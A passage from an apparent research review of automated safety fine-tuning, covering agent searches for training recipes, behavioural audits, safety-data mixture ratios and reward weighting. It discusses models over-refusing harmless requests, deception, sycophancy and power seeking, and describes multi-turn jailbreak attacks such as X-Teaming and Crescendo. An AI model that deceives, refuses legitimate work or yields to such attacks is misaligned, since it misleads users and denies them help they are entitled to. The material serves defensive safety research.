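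The training that produced these gains also made the models worse, mainly at following instructions. IFEval scores fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking winner, which has the best safety score in the table, also lost 10 points on GSM8K. All of these losses were small enough to pass the gate, but users would probably notice some of them.

### Results in open-ended audits

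In a behavioural audit, another model makes up new situations as it goes, instead of using a benchmark's fixed questions. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. Another reads the conversation and scores the worst behaviour in it from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents did not optimise this score in the ten main searches, and nobody used it to choose the winners. That makes it a better test than the held-out benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues used to choose among the leading recipes.

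The chosen recipes beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. However, the size of the gain varied much more than the benchmark scores would suggest. These are the results of three-turn audits for two failures, with 100 audits per recipe:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with one of the lowest-ranked recipes | 8.1 | 7.8 |
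| Trained with a recipe from the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning recipe | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On the benchmarks, the two winners closed similar shares of the headroom, 82% and 79%. In the audits, the prompt-injection winner closed 86% of the distance to a perfect score of 1. The deception winner closed only 28%, and its model still scored 5.7 for dishonesty, far from 1.

Moving from a middling recipe to the winning one also seems to have gained little. The winning deception recipe did no better, and the winning prompt-injection recipe was only slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal after a certain point, or that such small models can't become much safer in 30 minutes of training. The gains may also continue too slowly to show up in four recipes per failure. The lowest-ranked deception recipe made the model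 worse than no training at all, even though its benchmark score was positive.

### What the agents proposed

The searches produced 1,601 methods. SFT was the main type of training in 56% of them and preference tuning in 28%. Another 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs it gives under better conditions, for example when no user is pressing it to agree. Only two methods used RL, because RL is hard to fit into 30 minutes.

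The agents combined these standard methods with a few common additions:

- 63% included something to preserve general ability, either a KL penalty or some ordinary instruction data.
- 55% used matched pairs, which are examples that differ only in the feature the model should respond to.
- 24% edited the model's internal activations, for example by pushing them away from a direction associated with sycophancy.

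Most methods took some of their data from templates (94%), public datasets (88%) or the target model's own responses (74%).

The winning deception recipe trains the target model, Gemma, to keep its original answer when a prompt pressures or misleads it. For example, Gemma correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may change its answer if the user offers a tip or the prompt includes a document that names Sydney as the capital. The recipe first records Gemma's answers to neutral questions. It then adds pressure or a false claim to those questions and uses SFT to train Gemma to give the recorded answers anyway.

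Training only on false claims might teach the model to contradict everything. The agent therefore paired these examples with matching ones in which the claim is true and Gemma should agree with it. It also added harmless formatting instructions for Gemma to follow, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore whatever comes with a question. The dataset has 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

For each failure, the agents usually settled on one kind of training, usually the one that dominates the literature on that failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference tuning. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, however, the agents switched from SFT to preference tuning about halfway through, once preference tuning was scoring better.

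It's unclear whether this convergence is a problem. On average, a search reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of the run, and the agents spent the rest refining what they had. To force more variety, Chen and colleagues ran two further searches in which a judge model rejected any method that seemed too obvious. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. Forcing novelty can help, but these benchmark scores were a bad guide to when it did. In the audits, the novel power-seeking recipe was far safer than the ordinary one, while the novel sycophancy recipe was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

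### Do the agents need a forum and a literature review?

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system and repeated the sycophancy search, comparing the best score after 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Internet, literature review and forum | 23.3% |
| Internet and literature review, no forum | 17.1% |
| Literature review and forum, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

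The experiment is too small to show which parts matter. Scores are about six points higher with shared findings and, without internet access, almost nine points higher with the literature review. But each row is a single run, and scores vary by more than this when the same setup is run again. Scores in the table are also six points higher without internet access, and it is hard to believe that cutting it off improves the research.

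### Ten failures at once

A developer needs one model that avoids all of these failures, and a recipe that fixes one may worsen another. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two much larger searches, on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each search lasted a week and used 12 agents with eight GPUs each. The agents optimised for results on a Petri audit of 548 conversations that scored ten kinds of harm together, including deception, sycophancy, self-harm and child safety.

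The ordinary geometric mean would have been too strict here. The untrained models were already close to safe on most of the ten dimensions, and one that failed to improve would have set the total to zero. The new score takes the geometric mean only over the set I of dimensions that improved, then multiplies it by the fraction that did:

$$\text{score}=\frac{|I|}{10}\Big(\prod_{i\in I}c_i\Big)^{1/|I|}$$

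A recipe that closes 20% of the headroom on all ten dimensions scores 20%, while one that closes 50% on two dimensions and none on the other eight scores 10%.

Extra gates rejected models that refused more harmless requests, produced gibberish, got significantly worse on any dimension, or showed more signs of knowing that they were under test. The best score that passed every gate rose as follows:

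| Time | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 day | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| 3 days | 18.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 days | 21.6% | 38.7% |

The search on the 72B model found its winning recipe 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions replaced it. The search on the 32B model kept improving until 15 hours before the end. Both searches produced recipes that scored higher than their winners, some of them much higher, but all of these failed the over-refusal gate.

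The ten dimensions didn't conflict much with one another. About a third of the 32B submissions and 62% of the 72B submissions improved all ten. The 32B winner's gains were uneven, however. It closed 54% of the headroom on sexual content but only 9% on help with harmful tasks. It also closed more of the headroom on concealing uncertainty (43%) than on deception (23%), while in the small-model searches the order was reversed. How easy a failure is to fix may therefore depend on the model and the test.

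These searches succeeded in improving many behaviours together on fairly large models, but the average harm score fell only from 6.2 to 4.9 on the 32B model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the 72B model, on a scale where 1 is safe. The scores probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the agents were optimising for this same audit.

### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In the searches so far, a strong model improved much weaker ones. But developers will want to use the models they already have to make the next, stronger model safe. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 as the target. The target was slightly more capable, scoring 158 to the researcher's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability.

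The checkpoint had been through some supervised training that included alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested over 50 datasets against a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. That dataset had only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. By contrast, the published pipelines for two open models, Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat, used about 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons.

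This is the most striking result in the study, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. The figure is the best of more than 50 attempts at that one test, and there is no independent test to check it against. On the small models, the deception recipe closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks it was optimised for, but only 28% in an independent audit. The gap could be as large here, though it may be smaller.

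The comparison of dataset sizes is also rather generous, because the 2,400 examples came on top of earlier training and were meant only to reduce ten failures. Anthropic's full training has to cover much more. The experiment suggests that a small, well-chosen dataset can quickly fix failures that developers already know how to measure, but not that it could replace the rest of alignment training.

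### ReSI on four models

ReSI's search is narrower than that of Anthropic's agents, but Zheng and colleagues tested it on stronger models and against a harder attack, X-Teaming. In X-Teaming, a group of language models plans an attack, talks to the target over several turns and changes tactics when the target refuses. ReSI did not use X-Teaming for training or for choosing recipes. The table shows attack success on 159 harmful behaviours and two measures of usefulness.

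| Model | X-Teaming attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 85.7 → 84.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.2 → 86.3 |
| Safin-1 35B | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 77.1 → 79.4 |

Average attack success fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, compared with 56.69% for GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the four frontier models in the comparison. These are single runs, but a fall of 55 points is too large to be noise. The models did much better on attacks similar to those in training. For example, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Ministral fell from 85% to 2.6%. The defences therefore carried over only partly to a new kind of attack.

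Zheng and colleagues compared ReSI with two existing safety training methods. With A3, an earlier automated agent for safety fine-tuning, X-Teaming attacks still succeeded 69% of the time on average. MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, matched ReSI on Qwen but barely helped DeepSeek, where attacks still succeeded 97% of the time. The recipes that ReSI chose for DeepSeek and Safin-1 used A3's style of training but beat A3 on both models. This suggests that the search helps by choosing the data and settings for each model, even without a new training method.

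Ministral lost the most ability. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 71.2 to 66.2, in addition to the 3.3-point drop on MMLU-Pro. Its instruction-following score fell by almost three points. ReSI's gate doesn't test knowledge or reasoning, so it couldn't detect the larger losses. A3 and MAGIC also lowered Ministral's scores on both knowledge and science, so this model may be unusually easy to damage.

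ReSI's results on H-CoT, over-refusal and instruction following are less independent than its X-Teaming results, because the prompts it used to choose between recipes overlap with the final tests. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn against treating those scores as held-out evidence.

### Does Safin-1.5 confirm the result?

*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Safin-1, trained with the same search procedure, ReSI, on which X-Teaming success fell from 64.8% to 32.1%. The work comes from the same laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and shares many authors with the ReSI paper, so it is not an independent replication. The team also changed the model's architecture by moving hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity into separate parts of the network, which they delete before release. There is no X-Teaming score for the new architecture without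 ReSI, so it's impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the search.

On other tests, the team did report scores for the new architecture before and after safety training:

| Test | Before | After A3 | After ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-CoT attack success | 64.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmless requests answered | 95.2% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 92.6 | 72.5 | 87.1 |
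| MMLU-Pro | 79.2 | 79.8 | 76.8 |

ReSI did no better than A3 on H-CoT, and its main advantage was that it damaged instruction following much less. It still raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 8.4 points. That is well above the three points that ReSI's gate allows by default, perhaps because the gate relies on small samples of prompts. *Safin-1.5* therefore adds one more starting model on which the search reduced attacks, but with larger side effects than before. It isn't independent confirmation, which would require a different group to run ReSI.

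### What the experiments leave untested

The most important open question is whether the gains last. Developers usually train a model further after safety training, which may undo it. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues trained their finished models extensively on other tasks and then retested them.

Later training may undo the effects of the new recipes. The Safin-1.5 team used a standard unlearning method to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Safin-1, which lowered its score on a test of that knowledge from 82.6% to 56.9%. After ordinary post-training on 250 million tokens, the score was back at 81.7%. Removing knowledge is different from teaching a model to refuse or to be honest, so the new recipes may hold up better. But the Olmo 3 team saw refusal rates change a lot during RL on prompts unrelated to safety, so it would be unwise to assume that they will.

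The experiments also cover only failures that someone knows how to measure. An agent can't optimise against a failure that has no test, such as one that first appears in a new and more capable model. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each trial for such a failure would take days instead of 30 minutes, so an agent could no longer try 150 recipes in a weekend.

Losses of ability could go unnoticed for a similar reason. Anthropic's main searches checked knowledge, school maths and instruction following, but not coding, long documents or work with tools, so a recipe could make a model worse at any of those three and still win.

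## How much safety data should the mixture contain?

Published recipes often devote a small part of the mixture to safety. About 5% of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct were for safety, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives safety a fixed 5% weight in one stage of RL. Searches that repair a finished model tend to use much larger shares, such as 35% in the mixture found by a system called MOSAIC, because they leave out most of the general data the model has already been trained on. A safety percentage therefore means little unless you know what else is in the mixture.

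Developers have to limit how much safety data they add, because more of it can make a model refuse harmless requests and lose general skills. Some safety datasets also make a model easier to attack.

### Too many refusals

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable models only on refusals. After 10 training steps, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts. The other two did so within 30 steps.

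In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how much harmless data helps. They collected jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3 8B some of the time and trained the model on the half that worked most often, paired with safe responses the model had written. They then repeated the training with a harmless prompt after every jailbreak. These prompts looked like jailbreaks, for example by setting up a role-play.

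| Training data | Attack success | Refuses harmless lookalikes | Refuses ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and lookalikes, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The control in the second row shows that most of the over-refusal comes from the jailbreak data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Adding lookalikes reduced the increase in over-refusal by more than half and lost only three of the nine points of safety gained. The model still refused lookalikes more than twice as often as it did originally, so a one-to-one ratio wasn't enough here.

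Closely matched pairs may work better. The pairs in *Safety for Whom?* sharply reduced refusals of legitimate requests, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points on the two models tested. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested 15 combinations of safety examples and examples that counter over-refusal, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each.

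General data, such as ordinary questions and tasks, protects the model's other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept the safety data fixed at 4,000 examples and varied the general data from 4,000 to 20,000. More general data preserved more of the model's ability but weakened the safety gain.

The share of general data also affects over-refusal. The developers of Manacá, a small Brazilian Portuguese model, added many more refusals to their data while keeping the number of general examples fixed, which cut the general share from about 49% to 11%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) then varied only the general share, in steps from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% at a 50% share, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The fall is large enough to believe, but the rise is a difference between two refusals and four on a test of 34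 prompts, so it doesn't show that 50% is the best share.

One good argument for using more safety data than a search would choose is that the extra data helps safety survive later training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the safety share in SFT and then trained the models further on other data. A larger share helped safety survive the later training more than it improved safety at the start. A search that scores each model straight after safety training misses most of this benefit, so it will probably choose too little safety data for a model that will be trained further. Very large shares still reduced usefulness noticeably and did not improve immediate safety.

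### When safety data raise attack success

Developers often mix a little safety data into training for another task, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this precaution with three models and seven tasks, including maths, coding and translation. About one in a hundred training examples was a safety example, taken from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows the average attack success rate over the seven tasks.

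| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled attack success on Llama, although they made up only 1% of the data. Some of the dataset's supposedly safe responses aren't refusals. In one, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the response goes along with the idea. Llama already refused that request, so training on the example would teach it to comply.

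DataRx looks for examples that teach the model a refusal it lacks. It first records the model's internal activations on 100 refusals and 100 harmful responses, and averages each group. For any request x and response y, the refusal score R(x, y) measures how much closer the activations are to the average refusal than to the average harmful response. DataRx then ranks each example by

$$R(x,y_{\text{dataset}})-R(x,y_{\text{model}})$$

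where y_dataset is the response in the dataset and y_model is the one the model gives already. For a question about how to deface Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scores 0.14 and Llama's weaker response −0.10, so the example gets 0.24. For the insect question, the dataset's response scores −0.11 and Llama's refusal 0.16, so the example gets −0.27 and DataRx leaves it out.

Removing the bad examples seems to provide most of the benefit. A simpler method in the same comparison kept only refusals and sampled evenly across types of harm. With BeaverTails, it lowered the attack success rate on Llama from 59.2% to 27.9%, and DataRx's ranking lowered it by another 14 points. With Aegis, the simpler method came within two points of DataRx on both Llama and Qwen. The choice of dataset matters at least as much as the ranking, since random examples from Aegis did better than the best selection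 from BeaverTails on Llama and far better on Mistral.

Adding more safety data didn't make up for poor quality. In a test with models fine-tuned on maths, increasing the share of BeaverTails made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis cut attack success sharply, but larger amounts sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the models overfitted to a narrow set of risks.

Choosing examples that the model gets wrong may also make it refuse more harmless requests, which the main DataRx comparison doesn't measure. When Gupta and colleagues mixed lookalikes with the hardest jailbreaks instead of random ones, attack success on the 8B model fell from 7.9% to 5.1%, but refusals of harmless lookalikes rose from 30% to 49%. A search that selects hard examples therefore needs to measure over-refusal as well as attack success.

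### Predicting a mixture from small runs

Trying every mixture at full scale is expensive. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead predict the results from small runs. They divide the data into domains, such as maths and code, and predict each domain's validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text from that domain. Their formula for domain i is a power law:

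$$L_i\approx C_i\big(N_i+k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i$$

Here N is the total amount of training data and N_i is the amount from domain i. Training on one domain can help with another, as practice at following instructions helps a little with maths, so the term with k_i and α_i converts data from the other domains into an equivalent amount of data from domain i. E_i is the loss that no amount of data would remove. C_i sets the size of the removable loss, and β_i sets how quickly more data reduces it.

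To fit the formula, Li and colleagues train one model on equal amounts of data from every domain. For each domain, they train four more models with a third, half, twice and three times as much of that domain's data. With three domains, this takes 13 small runs. An optimiser then finds the proportions that minimise the sum of the predicted losses at the full budget.

As a hypothetical example of how the formula determines a mixture, suppose there are 125,000 examples to divide between general and safety data, and neither kind lowers the loss on the other. Let β be 0.5 for both, let C be 8 for general data and 1 for safety data, and count N in thousands. Without the fixed E terms, the total loss is 8/√N_general + 1/√N_safety.

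| Safety share | General loss | Safety loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.01 | 0.13 | 1.14 |

The best share of safety data is 20%. At that share, another thousand examples of either kind would reduce the total loss by the same amount, about 0.004. An extra safety example reduces the loss more than a general one below 20% and less above it. A developer who cares more about safety can give the safety loss more weight, which raises the best share.

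Real losses fall much more slowly than in this example. In the fit for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, β was between 0.043 and 0.051, so ten times as much data removes only 9 to 11% of the removable loss. Li and colleagues compared their predicted mixtures with a grid of 21 others on four models and three data budgets. The predicted mixtures' average perplexity, a measure based on the loss, was only 0.66% higher than that of the best mixture in the grid. That is a good result, but with such flat curves, many mixtures are probably close to the best one. The best proportions also changed with the data budget, so a mixture tuned on a small budget may be wrong for a large one.

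### Does a lower loss mean a safer model?

A search guided by validation loss could easily miss an important change in how often a model refuses, because the loss averages over every token of a response, while the first few tokens often determine whether the response is a refusal. If training raises the probability that a model opens with a refusal from 10% to 90% and changes nothing else, the model refuses nine times as often, but the average loss on a 100-token refusal falls by only (ln 9)/100, or about 0.02.

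*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a similar gap with DPO. After one run, the model assigned a higher implied reward to the refusal in almost every training pair, but when it wrote its own responses to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none. The paper explains that the training measure compares two fixed responses and doesn't test which response the model would begin to write on its own.

Li and colleagues' results include a partial test of whether validation loss predicts safety. They applied their method to Tülu 3's SFT data, which has a safety domain, and trained Llama 3.1 70B on four mixtures.

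| Mixture | Safety share | Safety perplexity (lower is better) | Safety score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.65% | 2.214 | 47.4 |
| Equal number of examples per domain | 6.04% | 2.380 | 51.8 |
| Equal number of tokens per domain | 16.67% | 2.312 | 49.0 |
| Optimised | 25.25% | 2.231 | 52.7 |

The mixture with the best safety perplexity had the worst safety score. The optimised mixture contained more than five times as much safety data as the original, but its safety perplexity was slightly worse. It still got the highest safety score, so the method may have found a good mixture even though the two measures matched poorly. However, instruction-following accuracy fell from 65.3% to 51.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted because they had to repeat a small set of instruction data many times to reach its new share of the mixture.

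The mismatch was also large on Orca, a second collection, which has no separate safety domain. For the same 70B model, the optimised mixture had a lower average loss than the original but scored 44.3 on safety, compared with 51.1 for the original.

The safety score averages ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Neither measures how often the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. The experiment therefore shows that loss predicts these two safety benchmarks poorly, but it doesn't show how well loss would predict refusals.

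A second formula could translate losses into behaviour. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from more than 200 validation losses. Its errors were low on 14 benchmarks, but these measured capabilities rather than safety. A version for safety would at least need separate validation sets for harmful requests and for harmless requests that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything does well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones.

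### MOSAIC, round by round

*MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) measures behaviour directly instead of predicting it from loss, and uses a language-model agent to adjust the mixture after each round of training and testing. The mixture combines conversations in which a user tries to extract harmful content over several turns, harmless requests that sound risky, and instructions whose requirements a program can check. Each round fine-tunes a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 8B on one million tokens.

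After each round, each response gets a score from 1 to 5 based on a checklist. The agent sees which kinds of prompt led to low scores and why. It then sets the proportions of the three sources, the weights of smaller groups within each source, and the types of failure to focus on. ReSI also searches over mixture proportions, but adjusts the data in less detail.

| Round | Safety / harmless / instruction data | Safety | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Instruction following |
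|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20% | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 40 / 40 / 20% | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 35 / 45 / 20% | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 35 / 45 / 20% | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 35 / 45 / 20% | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

The first mixture was half safety data. It improved safety by half a point but lowered helpfulness on harmless requests by one point. In round 1, the agent moved a tenth of the budget from safety to harmless requests, and both scores rose slightly. In round 2, it moved another twentieth, and the safety score rose by more than a point even though the mixture contained less safety data.

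The three proportions then stayed fixed, but the scores kept changing. In round 3, the agent concentrated on the failures it had found with harmless requests, and all three scores fell. In round 4, it brought back some simple safety conversations, used fewer of the most extreme harmless prompts and narrowed its focus. The safety score rose to 4.67, the best of the search.

Dou and Yang conclude that the later changes came from the choice of examples within each source. That is plausible, given how much the choice of examples mattered in the DataRx experiments. But Dou and Yang trained only one model on each mixture. Two models trained on identical data can differ, so without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the drop in round 3, or of the recovery after it, was due to chance.

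The internal tests for harmless requests and instruction following came from the same process as the training data, so the external tests are better evidence. Dou and Yang compared the round 4 model with the original model and with a model trained on one random mixture of the same size.

| Test | Original | Random mixture | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming attack success | 76.00% | 1.00% | 15.00% |
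| ActorAttack attack success | 51.00% | 21.50% | 26.00% |
| Crescendo attack success | 91.00% | 17.00% | 63.00% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 7.20% | 18.00% | 5.20% |
| Over-refusal on PHTest | 11.00% | 36.33% | 9.33% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 74.68 | 47.32 | 78.19 |

The random mixture did very well on X-Teaming and was safer than MOSAIC on all three attacks, but it more than doubled over-refusal on both tests and severely damaged instruction following. MOSAIC made the model considerably safer and kept it useful. It was weakest against Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, which still succeeded 63% of the time. A developer who cared only about such attacks would prefer the random mixture.

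The comparison shows that the mixture matters a great deal, but it is a weak test of the agent. The safety pool was much larger than the other two. If Dou and Yang drew the random examples uniformly from the three pools combined, nearly 80% of them would have been safety conversations, which would explain the over-refusal. MOSAIC also had five attempts, while the random baseline had one. Dou and Yang leave comparisons with random search and Bayesian optimisation for future work. In Chwa and colleagues' experiments, trying several random recipes and keeping the best captured most of the benefit of a search, so it might do so here. The MOSAIC search took only 2.2 hours on four GPUs, so a comparison with random search would be easy to run.

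### How A3 builds and weights its data

MOSAIC chooses from existing data, while A3, an agent from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also writes new data. A3 starts from a single example of bad behaviour and works out how widely the problem extends (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026).

The agent begins with a hypothesis about what triggered the failure. It then proposes new hypotheses, each changing at most two things about an earlier one, such as the topic or the way the conversation builds up. For each hypothesis, a tool called Bloom generates 20 harmful queries. The agent makes 20 benign counterparts by replacing the harmful parts, so the two sets differ mainly in the feature that should change the model's response. It tests the target model on both sets and uses the results to choose what to explore next. Ten iterations, with five or six hypotheses each, produce roughly 1,000 to 1,200 queries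 of each kind.

What counts as benign depends on the failure:

- For sycophancy, the harmful conversations have a user who wrongly rejects a correct answer. In the benign ones, the model's first answer was wrong and the user is right to object, so the model should agree.
- For political neutrality, the model should present several views on contested questions but answer factual and apolitical questions without hedging.
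- For nested jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one prompt, the benign queries use the same tricks to ask for something safe.

A3 sets aside some hypotheses that differ markedly from the rest as an out-of-distribution test. A second agent then runs SFT about 30 times. Before each run, it reads the log of earlier runs and chooses the weight of each hypothesis, the share of general data, and training settings such as the learning rate. The general data are the target model's earlier responses to ordinary prompts, which encourage it to keep behaving as it did before.

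The agent looks for a recipe that produces a model that fails on fewer than 5% of harmful queries and loses no more than 1% on capability benchmarks. Among the recipes that meet both limits, the best is the one with the lowest false-positive rate, which is how often the model is overly defensive on benign queries. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the responses. Its instructions include whether each query is unsafe and what a good response would do, which makes grading easier.

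On the out-of-distribution test for sycophancy, A3 brought Qwen2.5 7B's failure rate to 5.3%, just above the limit, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The fixes also carried over to benchmarks that other researchers had written:

| Qwen2.5 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| MMLU-Pro after the sycophancy fix | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Political neutrality benchmark (higher is better) | 45.7% | 70.4% |
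| MMLU-Pro after the neutrality fix | 52.9% | 52.4% |

These are large improvements with little visible loss of knowledge. However, a model that failed on about 5% of A3's own sycophancy queries still scored 42% on the outside benchmark. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that A3's hypotheses covered only part of the problem. The capability limit, a loss of 1%, is also hard to enforce because the MMLU-Pro scores have a margin of error of 2.5 points. The capability benchmarks in these tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, don't measure instruction following, the ability that A3 damaged most on Safin-1.5.

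A3 beat random mixtures that took 85% of their data from A3's own queries, with the harmful share of those queries ranging from 10% to 90%. The random mixtures all used the same hand-tuned settings, so some of A3's advantage may come from its own tuning of the settings. A3 also beat a method that generated ten times as many jailbreak prompts as it needed and trained on the 10% that drew the worst responses. That method left a failure rate of 19% on validation queries and 12.7% on the out-of-distribution test. Fine-tuning Qwen on an existing sycophancy dataset, with the general data and settings that A3 had found, made it more sycophantic. The last two results fit the DataRx finding that the content of the safety data matters more than the amount.

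### Reusing a mixture on another model

When the A3 team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the random-mixture baseline, using the settings that had worked for Qwen2.5 7B, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. The questions have up to ten options, so 12% is close to guessing.

The agent avoided this collapse by giving 85% of the budget to general data and 15% to the sycophancy fix. Llama kept its abilities, but the failure rate fell by only about two points and the false-positive rate by about six. The test doesn't show whether the mixture or the other settings caused the damage, because a learning rate that suits one model can be too high for another. The team recommends mixing safety data into a model's general post-training from the start, instead of fine-tuning a finished model.

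Zbib and colleagues found that the best ratio of harmless examples to refusals also varies between models. They aimed for at least 90% refusal of harmful prompts with as few refusals of harmless prompts as possible. A ratio of 95 to 5 suited the model ALLaM, which refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of harmless ones. At the same ratio, Fanar refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts. Fanar needed 80 to 20 to reach 90%, and its average over three runs still fell slightly short. The best ratio also depends on the target. Raising the target from 90% to 95% increased refusals of harmless prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points in the models that could reach it, and Fanar couldn't reach it with any of the recipes tried. These searches didn't hold the amount of training constant, so Zbib and colleagues don't claim that the ratio alone caused the differences.

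Model size matters too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes applying the same safety data and recipe to models of 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger model had about half the over-refusal rate of the smaller one. A mixture tuned on a small model might therefore include more harmless examples than a larger model needs.

The effect of model size also seems to differ between failures. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured the training compute needed to reduce several failures to a fixed rate in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For a model ten times as large, correcting false answers took about the same compute, while correcting risky inclinations that the model reports having took roughly three times as much. The results for sycophancy were too uncertain to classify. Training on one example takes about ten times as much compute on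 a model ten times as large, so these figures imply that the larger model needs about a third as many examples for risky inclinations and less than a tenth as many for false answers. A mixture balanced for a small model would then have the wrong proportions for a large one. The compute needed also grew faster with size among the larger models in the study, so the reduction in examples may be smaller at the sizes that leading developers train.

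## Can the weights in a safety reward be fitted automatically?

Like the data, the reward in RL needs balancing. A response can be harmful, unhelpful or preachy, and the weights determine which of these faults the model learns to avoid most strongly. In 2024, Mu and colleagues showed that a program can fit the weights in minutes, given a ranking of good and bad responses to fit them to. Later methods automate other parts of the reward, such as choosing or writing the rules.

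### From rules to a reward

Mu and colleagues took the kind of instructions that researchers write for human annotators and split them into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". They had noticed that language models judge single statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

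A language model grader reads the prompt, the response and one proposition, and answers yes or no. The probability of a "yes" becomes a feature. Rules then rank responses by the combination of propositions they satisfy. If the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks highest, a judgemental refusal ranks lower, and a response that complies ranks lowest. If the request is harmless, a helpful answer ranks highest and a refusal lowest. Each type of response therefore has its own set of features, with 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

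The total reward for a response is

$$R_{\text{tot}}=R_{\text{rm}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i$$

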